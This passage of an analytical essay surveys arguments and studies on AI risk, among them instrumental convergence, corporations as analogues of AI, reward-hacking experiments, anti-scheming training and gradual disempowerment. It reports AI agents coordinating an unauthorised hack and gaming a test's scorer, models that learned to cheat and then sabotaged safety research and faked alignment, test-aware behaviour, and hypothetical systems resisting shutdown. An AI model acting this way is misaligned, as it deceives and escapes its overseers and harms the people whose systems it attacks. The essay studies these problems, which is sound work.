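The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the first view in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If it can plan, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't play chess while it is off. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, because they would improve its play. Omohundro expected such tendencies in any sufficiently advanced system with goals, unless its designers took care to counteract them.

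In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated two claims that this argument treats as one. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so anyone who accepts Hume's view of reason will find the thesis easy to believe. He thought it held even if Hume was wrong, and borrowed Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own pain on every day except future Tuesdays. Most people would call this man irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and would schedule all his painful operations for Tuesdays.

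Bostrom's other claim is instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means. They would try to stay in existence, keep their goals unchanged, and gain resources and better technology. His best-known illustration is a machine whose final goal is to make paperclips. Even without any hostility toward people, it would have reason to harm them, because they might switch it off and are made of atoms it could use.

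A hypothetical example shows why survival is useful for so many goals. Suppose a system can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and bring about any one of nine others. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, it will need to stay on to reach its top choice in nine cases out of ten. With n outcomes available to a running system, the share is n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as the system becomes able to do more. But this result assumes a random ranking, and developers don't choose goals at random. A system that prefers above all to stop when people ask would let them switch it off, however many other things it could do.

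Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers can't give a system such a preference with present methods. Developers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, not by writing goals into it, and they understand very little of what the numbers do. Training favours systems that get results, and a system that keeps finding ways round obstacles gets more results. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that training makes a system more persistent in pursuing whatever inner aims happened to produce good scores.

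Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced a liking for sweetness because sweet food supplied energy. Once people understood enough chemistry, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. An observer who knew only what selection had favoured could not have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's aims to differ from its developers' in a similar way once it has more options than it had in training, and they think a much more intelligent system would then use up what people need to live.

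The comparison with evolution shows that training for one thing can produce a taste for another, but it is a poor guide to how far the two will diverge. Most people who drink diet cola still feed their children, which is behavior that evolution selected for. Nobody inspected and corrected the results of evolution, either, while developers can test a model and train it again. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this helps only while the system is too weak to resist correction, so developers would have to get its goals right before then.

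### Whether a full reasoner would keep its goal

All these versions rely on the same premises:

1. The system has a goal that stays the same over time and across situations.
2. It searches effectively for ways to achieve that goal.
3. Its reasoning does not lead it to revise the goal.

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) challenge the third premise. They argue that the argument that advanced AI is dangerous uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that could outwit humanity would need general intelligence, which in people includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for the narrower skill of finding ways to achieve a given goal. A machine that could think well about everything except whether to make paperclips would have an odd gap in its abilities.

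Defenders of the thesis deny that there has to be a gap. The machine might understand every argument against making paperclips, and even write the best of them, but it has only its present goal to judge by when it considers changing that goal. If it predicts a million paperclips from keeping the goal and ten from adopting human ethics, it will keep the goal. Yudkowsky makes the same point with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse the pill, even though he would be content with his new desires after taking it. A follower of Kant can object that reason supplies its own standard, but Bostrom's answer about the man and his Tuesdays applies here too. A machine that ignored that standard might be irrational in Kant's sense and still plan extremely well.

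This reply succeeds if the machine already has a definite goal to judge by, but people often don't have one. Someone choosing a career may find out what she wants only by arguing about it with friends, and until then she has no fixed quantity to maximise. A system trained on an enormous amount of human argument might resemble her more than the paperclip machine. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) draw attention to the first two premises for a similar reason in *The Hot Mess of AI*. The usual scenario assumes that systems with a wrong objective "remain coherent optimizers over a long horizon", but language models have to be trained to optimise anything at all. Experiments are needed to find out whether training gives them lasting goals.

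### Corporations as the machines we already have

The institutional case begins with the observation that a system with great abilities and a narrow goal would be nothing new. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*, a 2013 essay, discusses a story about an AI that people reward by pressing a button. The AI behaves well until it is powerful enough to kill everyone and have a machine press the button. The essay replies that "we already have one of those." Profit-maximising firms have done a great deal of good, but they harm people in many important cases and are very good at getting what they need from governments. Perhaps profit was close to human welfare for a long time without being the same thing. Nobody noticed the difference as long as inventing better products was the best way to make money, and then firms became able to reshape the world around themselves.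 The essay describes this argument as hastily thrown together, and concedes that the claim about past benefits might not survive a careful look at colonialism and racism.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang sharpened the argument in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. Elon Musk had described an AI that covers the earth with strawberry fields because its job is to pick strawberries. Chiang asked why technologists found this plausible, and suggested that they were picturing their own companies, which pursue growth the same way. He thought the strawberry machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether it should be doing this. Executives have that ability as people, but he argued that the market doesn't reward them for using it and that they learn from the market to let profit decide what is good. This applies Müller and Cannon's objection to institutions, since the people in a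 company can reflect on its goal without the goal changing.

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, accepts much of the comparison and agrees that it is useful to treat a corporation as an agent whose real goals may differ from its stated ones. But he points out that a corporation is made of people, which limits how far it can outdo them. A company can divide a rocket into engines, structures and electronics, and so design a better one than any single engineer could. It has a wider range of skills than one person, but its work on each part is no better than the best person working on that part can produce.

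When people can't divide a task, a company can still collect many suggestions and choose the best. Miles models the quality of one person's idea as a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. An exact calculation gives the following averages for the best idea in a group.

| People who suggest an idea | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
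| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |

The last 900 people add only 15 points. Real companies would do worse, because colleagues tend to think alike and somebody has to recognise the best idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that expert commentators first took for a mistake. A committee of Go players would have rejected it. Miles adds that a company can do a lot of work at once but can't react faster than the people in it, which often gives governments time to respond. Brad DeLong's *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* describes markets and bureaucracies as "slow-AI" systems, and the new ones as fast and possibly autonomous in the future.

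Miles's reply doesn't refute the main point of the analogy, since it concerns how much a corporation can do and barely addresses the corporation's goals. The analogy and the reply could both be right, because a faulty goal does harm at human levels of ability and more harm above them. Intelligence makes a faulty goal much more harmful when the system can use it to gain resources or to escape the rules that confine it. In the 10-hour agency, the clever planner did no more damage than the dull clerk because both had only ten hours to misuse and couldn't get more. Omohundro's chess robot isn't limited in this way, since it can try to take hours from other people.

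A corporation's staff also limit it, which Miles's calculation leaves out. They have consciences, families and other loyalties, so they sometimes refuse an order or call a newspaper. This is a reason to think a profit-seeking company pursues its narrow goal less single-mindedly than a machine might.

### Has technology already escaped control?

Ellul's followers object that both sides in this dispute imagine a future loss of control. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, defines a technology as out of control when it works against human purposes and people have no obvious way to make it serve those purposes again. A rogue technology, by contrast, is one that people would recognise as an opponent. On this account, modern technique is already out of control without being rogue, because schools and workplaces train people to want what is efficient, and hardly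 anyone experiences this as a defeat.

Heystee thinks Bostrom and groups such as the Center for AI Safety make three mistakes. They look for a particular machine that might misbehave and could be contained, when the pressure for efficiency runs through all of society and cannot be switched off. They assume people can still choose the good parts of AI and leave out the bad. They also place the danger in the future. Heystee does not dismiss their practical worries, and is willing to accept their estimates of how likely a disaster with a superintelligent machine would be.

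The evidence for the second charge is thin. Heystee agrees with Ellul that nuclear power could not have come without the bomb. Yet Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942, more than two years before anyone exploded a nuclear weapon. The reactor was part of the bomb programme, so wartime politics linked the two, and those politics might have been different. Austria's unused nuclear power station and Europe's ban on cattle hormones also show that people can refuse an efficient method.

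The first charge is more useful. If competition drives companies to build systems they can't control, confining one machine would leave the cause in place. But calling both a society that gradually adapts to its tools and a machine that resists correction "out of control" hides a practical difference. A legislature can take ten years to change its mind about the first, but may not have that long to deal with the second.

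### Agents, or something more like a library?

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large language models belong with print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that other people produced. They reject the idea that these models are agents. A large language model uses statistics to estimate which words are likely to follow which in a vast collection of human writing. In their view, it is a summary, like a price or a census category, and nobody can recover from it the detail it leaves out. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

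On their account, intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. They found large models "fundamentally different" and denied that more data and computing power would change this. They accepted that some future artificial system might have these abilities.

This position also counts against the corporation analogy. People find large systems hard to think about, so they turn them into characters. Farrell and colleagues think we do this with states and markets as well as with chatbots. If they are right, Quiet Babylon's feral capitalism and Bostrom's paperclip machine both come from the mistake of treating a large system as a character.

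Their description still fits a model that only continues a text. It fits less well when developers train the model by reward, give it tools and let it work for hours without supervision. Over several days in July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents coordinated the hack on a message board that nobody had authorized. About 1,200 agents used the board, each from its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep it isolated. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, the agents worked on getting a test's scorer to accept cheated results.

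These agents acted on the world and adjusted to what they found, which covers most of the abilities on the 2025 list. It is less clear whether they set themselves new goals, because the score they pursued came from a test that people had written. The essay's political questions about who owns such systems and which laws will temper them are as pressing as before. But these agents organised a break-in, so the claim that such systems are no more agents than a library catalogue is no longer a good reason to set the older worry aside.

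### What happens when the reward is wrong

Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning. A program scores each attempt at a task, and the developers adjust the model to produce more of whatever scored well. The score is a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies, and a model can learn to earn the score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained models on coding tasks with loopholes that allowed cheating. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and fake agreement with their trainers' aims, although the tasks concerned only code. Adding an instruction that described the cheating as acceptable largely prevented this other misbehaviour, but the models cheated just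 as before.

Jose and Stastny independently repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model whose weights anyone can download. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests incorrect, so that only cheating could pass. They also prepared a version without the loopholes as a control. They then measured misconduct in unrelated situations. In one, the model worked as a trading assistant and learned that its role would grow if one more human manager broke the compliance rules. The researchers checked whether it would invent a violation and blame somebody. They combined ten such measures into one score, where higher means worse.

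Misconduct rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to. Under an instruction that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case, the model cheated but scored about as well on the other measures as models that had never cheated. In another replication attempt, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the instruction, so its effect may depend on the model or the tasks.

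The models behaved differently with and without the instruction, even though the tasks and the reward were the same, which suggests that the reward alone did not determine what they came to pursue. One possible explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions learns something like "I am the kind of system that cheats", while a model that has permission learns only how to pass a test. People similarly distinguish a burglar from a locksmith whom the owner has hired to try the doors.

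Jose and Stastny then tried to supply the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a good way for developers to find and repair weaknesses. The model's answers then supported this view when it was questioned, and continued to do so in debate. But after the same training by reward, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five ordinary runs (higher is worse). Chance alone would put the four highest of the nine scores in that group with a probability of 1/126, or about 0.008. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and bad conduct instead of breaking it as intended. In this experiment, the model's stated beliefs about its goal were a poor guide to its behavior after further training.

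Anthropic has also tested a much larger model, the size of Claude Opus. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained it on 80 of the company's own training environments that they knew were open to cheating. In simulations where a grader would score the result, the model went to extreme lengths, including attacking computer systems without authorisation. The model they started from never made such an attack. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training could plausibly have contributed to recent real incidents.

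Where there was no clear grader, the same model appeared well behaved. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or to gain reward beyond the current task. This is compatible with instrumental convergence, because a system whose only goal is a high score on its current task has little use for surviving after the task ends. Bostrom's argument applies most strongly to long-term goals, and this training seems to have produced a goal that extends only to the next grade. Pursuing that goal still led the model to attack other people's systems in the simulations.

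MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a finding by Thaman that in 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes the model wrote out an explicit rationale, often one that treated the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. MIRI also cites several sources that report longer and more complex exploits. These are some evidence that better reasoning makes a faulty reward more harmful, since a weaker model couldn't have carried out the longer exploits. MIRI has argued for years that advanced AI is dangerous, so its choice of evidence deserves some caution.

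### Consistent errors and random ones

A model with a fixed wrong goal should fail in the same direction every time. Hägele and colleagues tested whether AI systems do. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the correct answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has an average squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half also has an error of 9, but its average is correct, so all its error is variance. If a model answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half, its average is 3 and its error is 13, with 9 from bias and 4 from variance. The researchers call the share due to variance error-incoherence, which here is 4/13, or about 31 per cent.

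They gave Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family questions in science and general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, generally with at least 30 attempts at each. On all of these tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because hard questions take longer. But on the same question, attempts with longer than usual reasoning were also more incoherent, although about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and less coherent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

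Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That weakens the second premise, effective search, at least for long tasks. But they measure incoherence as a share of total error, and that share can rise even when both random and consistent error fall. If a model's total error falls from 10 to 2 while the incoherent share rises from 50 to 90 per cent, its consistent error falls from 5 to 0.2 and its random error from 5 to 1.8.

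A more important limit here is that the target in these tasks was right, because the researchers wanted the models to pass the test. They note that where developers specify the wrong objective, the resulting error could come to dominate as models improve, since better training removes the other errors but not that one. The 10-hour agency had the same problem. Averaging E attempts also reduces variance to about 1/E of its size, though it can't undo an action such as deleting a file. The agents in July 2026 kept up a common effort for days, which suggests that groups of agents can sustain a purpose longer than one would expect from these experiments with older, single models.

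### Teaching a model to reason about its rules

If the danger comes from too little reasoning, making a model think about what its developers want before it acts should reduce it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, tried this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult a written specification in their reasoning. Its main rule forbade covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or hiding relevant information from the user. Across 26 kinds of test unlike those in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

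Some of this large improvement may come from models that recognise a test and behave accordingly. After the training, their written reasoning mentioned more often that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered that reasoning to make the models more aware of being tested, and more common when they removed such thoughts. The training also gave the models new rules and more practice in thinking about them at the same time, so even if no model could recognise a test, the result would not show whether the rules or the practice had helped.

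### What each comparison held fixed

Researchers have to separate the effects of reasoning from those of the imposed goal by changing one and keeping the other fixed. The studies differ in how closely they do this.

| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jose and Stastny: tasks with and without loopholes | Whether cheating earned the reward | The starting model | The imposed goal |
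| Jose and Stastny: with and without permission to cheat | The instruction | The starting model, the tasks and the reward | The imposed goal, if it includes instructions |
| Qi and colleagues: before and after training | Reward for cheating, and practice at hard tasks | The starting model | The imposed goal, less cleanly |
| Hägele and colleagues: small and large models | Ability | The questions, with a sound target | Neither, though it weakens the picture of a single-minded optimiser |
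| OpenAI and Apollo: before and after training | The rules and the habit of reasoning about them | The starting model | Cannot separate them |
| The Hugging Face incident | Nothing, since there was no comparison | Nothing | Cannot separate them |

The best-controlled experiments suggest that the danger lies more in the imposed goal than in the reasoning. They also show that "imposed" is too simple a word, because a model's aims depend on how it interpreted the task as well as on what earned a high score. This partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that developers don't get the goals they train for. But the results also give some reason for hope, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not share, since in one experiment a single sentence of instruction changed the outcome.

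Even when an AI system clearly causes harm, it can be unclear whose goal it served. In simulations with models from six companies, Anthropic (2026) distinguishes harmful compliance, where a model follows a user's harmful request, from agentic misalignment, where the model pursues a motivation of its own. Harmful compliance is exactly parallel to an official carrying out a bad order. A model that cheats to get a better score from a grader falls somewhere between the two, because somebody built the grader but nobody asked the model to cheat.

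The evidence that reasoning is dangerous in itself is still mostly theoretical. The growing complexity of exploits suggests that ability amplifies the harm from a bad reward, and Miles's comparison with corporations gives a reason to expect this to continue beyond human levels. Researchers could test this directly by training a series of increasingly capable models on the same flawed reward and a matching series on a sound one. If misconduct grew with ability only under the flawed reward, the goal would be the source of the harm and reasoning would amplify it. If it grew under both, that would support Omohundro and Bostrom's argument that capable goal pursuit is dangerous even when developers have set the target well.

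## What changes when AI takes over work inside institutions

Suppose a ministry replaces its benefits clerks with an AI system that has no aims of its own and applies the thirty-day rule exactly as written. The experiments on faulty rewards give no reason to fear this system, because it never cheats or sabotages anything, but the ministry still changes because the clerks did more than apply the rule. One kept a file open for an extra week because she knew the local hospital was slow. Another complained to his union, and a third talked to a newspaper. All of them voted, and they spent their wages in shops, which gave the shops a reason to stock what clerks wanted. None of this was in their job descriptions, but it tied the ministry and the surrounding economy to what people need.

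Such ties sometimes matter a great deal. In August 1991 officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within a day. The ties also often fail, as they did among the policemen at Józefów and the staff who complained about Robodebt.

Even if each official is unlikely to refuse an unlawful order, a scheme that needs many officials is likely to be exposed. Suppose it needs 100, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing and telling the public why. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If copies of one AI model do all 100 jobs, they will probably respond to the same order in much the same way. If that model is as likely to refuse as one official, the public has only about a 2 per cent chance of hearing about the scheme. But if developers successfully trained the model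 to refuse such orders, every copy would refuse, whereas human staff hardly ever all refuse together. Resistance would therefore depend on whoever trains and instructs the model.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this reasoning to whole societies. They use "alignment" for institutions as well as for AI systems, to mean how far a system produces what people want from it. Their argument has six claims:

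1. Economies, cultures and states now produce roughly what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems aligned deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
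5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when a company uses its profits to change the law.
6. If the systems drift away from human wishes together, people could lose the power to direct resources or events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

The economic part of the argument rests on two figures for the United States. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), and pay for labour about 60 per cent. The first figure divides GDP by who buys the output, and the second by who receives the income. In such an economy, people mostly work to supply other people. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas want wages, and because she has wages of her own. Kulveit and colleagues write that labour's share has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Other measures show it falling by several percentage points since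 about 2000, before AI could have had much effect on it.

People can lose influence without becoming poorer. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. AI then raises output to 600 while total wages stay at 60. If prices stay the same, workers can buy what they bought before. But their share of output has fallen from 60 per cent to 10 per cent, so firms have much less reason to care what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and materials until many people can't afford necessities.

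Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make governments less dependent on their citizens. A government that can tax the profits of AI companies needs less tax from them, and one with automated police doesn't have to worry that its officers will refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so have less reason to listen to taxpayers.

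Political scientists disagree about how strong that effect is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and mineral wealth to produce dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took control of revenue that had gone to foreign companies. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, which suggests that good institutions can survive oil wealth if they exist before it arrives. But every oil state has needed human soldiers, police and officials, so the comparison may understate the effect of full automation.

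### Why obedient systems would not be enough

Much research on AI safety aims to make each system do what its operator wants. Kulveit and colleagues think societies could drift even if that research succeeded. For example, a company's hiring system might correctly report that software is cheaper than staff, its legal assistant might draft an excellent brief against a tax on software, and its advertising system might persuade voters that the tax would eliminate jobs. Each system would have done its job well and without deception, and the dismissed staff would have less money and influence. The company's directors may regret this, but like the paint firms, they have to match their rivals.

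One part of society may also fail to correct another. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, it solves their immediate problem but gains power over them, because they depend on it for income and it no longer depends on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. They conclude that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, though they believe people can still intervene.

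The claims about lost leverage are the best supported, since strikes and tax revolts work only against someone who needs the strikers or the taxes. The final claim is much less secure because it requires AI to replace people in nearly everything, several institutions to go wrong together, and nobody to reverse the trend in time. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely that is. Another objection is that human shareholders would still own the companies and want things from them. Against this, Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of the country's wealth when industrialisation began but still lost power to entrepreneurs who understood the new economy better.

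### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios like the one Kulveit and colleagues describe include feedback that increases the danger but none that limits it. He attributes this to technological determinism, which critics also accused Ellul of. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe a society whose members do nothing as it moves towards disaster, although people have repeatedly organised opposition during periods of rapid technical change.

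Jedlička first considers how people interpret what is happening to them. Customers who believe a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, even if its accounts were sound. Similarly, workers who blame AI for their dismissal may organise against it, whether or not AI was the cause. Many of those now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Jedlička imagines a political conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths, because their laws and institutions differ.

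Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point when reactions to the expected arrival of very powerful AI become strong enough to redirect its development. A prediction of disempowerment could then prove false because it frightened people into preventing the disempowerment.

His criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, protest and revolution, and argue that automation would weaken all three. His historical examples are also better evidence that people resist than that they succeed. The British government sent troops against the machine-breakers and made their crime punishable by death in 1812, and mechanised production continued to spread.

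A more encouraging case is the 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, the union of American screenwriters, which Jedlička mentions only in passing. After 148 days the writers won a contract that bars studios from treating AI as a writer or making writers use it. They won largely because studios still needed scripts from people. This supports both Jedlička's view that organised workers can change how employers use a technology and Kulveit and colleagues' view that workers' power comes from being needed. The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. People who organise while employers and governments still depend on them may be able to secure rules that last, but if they wait until the harm is obvious, they may have little left to withhold. Jedlička allows that disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it.

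### The official who never objects

Officials with no private interests would complete the rationalisation that Weber described, which is part of AI's attraction for governments. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an AI system under proper control doesn't take bribes, build a following or defy its superiors out of conviction. Dean Ball, later the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, wrote in March 2025 that a chief executive's order now loses something each time one manager passes it to the next. He expected thousands or millions of AI agents to carry out such orders at once.

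Weber's official was supposed to object to a bad order before obeying it. He also applied general rules, which a claimant could read and use to predict the decision. Nobody can read a language model's workings as rules, and it may answer differently if someone rewords the question. An office that relied on a language model could easily calculate more and follow rules less than the office it replaced, as happened under Robodebt with much simpler software.

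In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier build on Herbert Simon's account of bounded rationality to describe what governments might gain from AI. They assume that AI will soon match or exceed human decision-making in every field. It could then relieve the shortage of attention that Simon thought shaped every organisation. A single vast system might work on many problems in parallel, or separate AI agents might weigh each case without emotion and treat similar cases alike. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, people might not be able to understand the state's decisions, the state might stop serving society's wider goals, and citizens might lose some of their liberty.

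Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026), replying in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also start from Simon but draw the opposite conclusion. They quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht's remark that "you can't optimize a trade-off." They think much of a bureaucracy's difficulty comes from having to serve several goals that can't be measured on a common scale. In their view, more computing power doesn't solve this problem.

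One example is the Work Projects Administration, an American relief agency of the 1930s and 1940s. Its goals were to revive the economy and help the unemployed, but the same dollar often couldn't do both. Suppose officials score three plans from 0 to 100 on each goal.

| Plan | Revives the economy | Helps the unemployed now | Total if revival counts 51% | Total if revival counts 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
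| Large dams | 100 | 20 | 60.8 | 59.2 |
| Mixed projects | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Hand labour on roads | 20 | 100 | 59.2 | 60.8 |

The scores are invented, but they show the difficulty. Changing the weight by two percentage points moves the best plan from one extreme to the other, and nobody can work out the right weight from data on dams or roads. People can't solve this problem by calculation either. They bargain, settle for something tolerable and revise it when somebody protests, and an AI system could help with all of that. But if the ministry just asks a model for the best plan, the model will use some weighting that no voter or minister chose and that may be hard to discover afterwards.

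Farrell and Shalizi also expect people to exploit whatever AI summaries leave out. China's leaders have judged provincial officials by figures such as economic growth, and the officials learned to improve the figures. If the leaders instead ask a language model to report on those officials, the officials can have subordinates write documents that lead the model to a flattering conclusion. In a dictatorship, people who fear the police also hide their opinions, so the model has little evidence for predicting unrest.

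Farrell and Shalizi do not share the assumption that AI will soon match people at everything, and their case is weaker if it does. A much better system might detect flattery that today's models miss, but it still couldn't show that reviving the economy matters more than feeding a family this winter. They make only a "hesitant bet" that governments will find AI-assisted bureaucracy harder to control than either its critics or its supporters expect.

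### Could AI give every case proper attention?

AI might also repair one of bureaucracy's oldest faults, its neglect of individual circumstances. A form has a limited number of boxes, and an overworked clerk can't read twenty pages about one person, but a language model can. It might find that a claimant's missing letter is still at the hospital and request it. Farrell and Shalizi see promise in related uses. Models can connect a field office's files in Nebraska with statistics from Florida that no single official might ever have read together. They can also translate between the jargons of the army and the navy, whose different terms have caused serious failures of coordination.

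But understanding a case helps only if someone is allowed to act on it. The naturalisation bureau understood Bernt Balchen's case but had no authority to make an exception.

Farrell and Shalizi also warn that statistical models do best on common cases and worst on rare ones, sometimes without any indication that the result is uncertain. A clerk who meets a strange case may rethink what the policy is for, but a model may simply apply the usual pattern.

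| Who decides | Errors in 99,000 ordinary claims | Errors in 1,000 unusual claims | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 4,950 (5%) | 200 (20%) | 5,150 |
| AI model | 1,980 (2%) | 500 (50%) | 2,480 |

The model makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the clerks, so a ministry that looks only at the total will choose it. But people with unusual claims are two and a half times as likely to get a wrong decision. A good appeal system could correct this. If all 500 people whose unusual claims were wrongly decided could reach a clerk who corrected four in five of the errors, only 100 errors would remain, fewer than under the clerks alone. The ministry would then have to keep experienced clerks, though, and clerks gain experience by deciding ordinary claims. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers to stop training people for work they plan to automate, so within a generation there might be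 no one able to hear these appeals.

### Giving dishonest orders to a machine

A superior who wants something dishonest done usually has to ask somebody, and may be ashamed to ask or may be refused. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether delegating to a machine makes dishonesty easier. Participants earned more for reporting higher die rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. One group of delegators wrote rules, such as what to report when the die showed 3. Another group chose the machine's training examples. A third set a dial between accuracy and profit and left the machine to work out what to report.

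About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves, and about 75 per cent when they had to write out rules for the machine. Of those who only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit, between 12 and 16 per cent chose full accuracy. An earlier version, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports that cheating rose with vaguer instructions, whether delegation was optional or required. The dial closely resembles an official target, because a person can turn it towards profit without telling the machine to lie, much as the British government set targets for ambulance trusts without telling them to alter their records.

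Participants also wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. They didn't consistently ask models to cheat more often than they asked humans, but the models were far more likely than humans to follow fully dishonest instructions. Adding an explicit ban on cheating in that particular task made the models less likely to comply, but usually didn't stop them completely.

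These results support the claim that human staff act as a brake, but they probably exaggerate its strength. A participant in an online experiment loses little by refusing, while an official may lose his job. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and developers can train newer ones to refuse, though companies may not want to sell a model that refuses its customers' orders.

### Training models to win

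An institution that rewards whatever wins may encourage dishonesty even if nobody asks for it. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title borrows Scott Alexander's image of destructive competition. They had two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and instructed them to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing versions, and a simulated audience of 20 characters chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In one form of training, the model also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave.

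After training, the models usually did better with the audience than before. Another AI model then checked their messages for harmful content. The results below are for the training that included the audience's reasons.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescribing a product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
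| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

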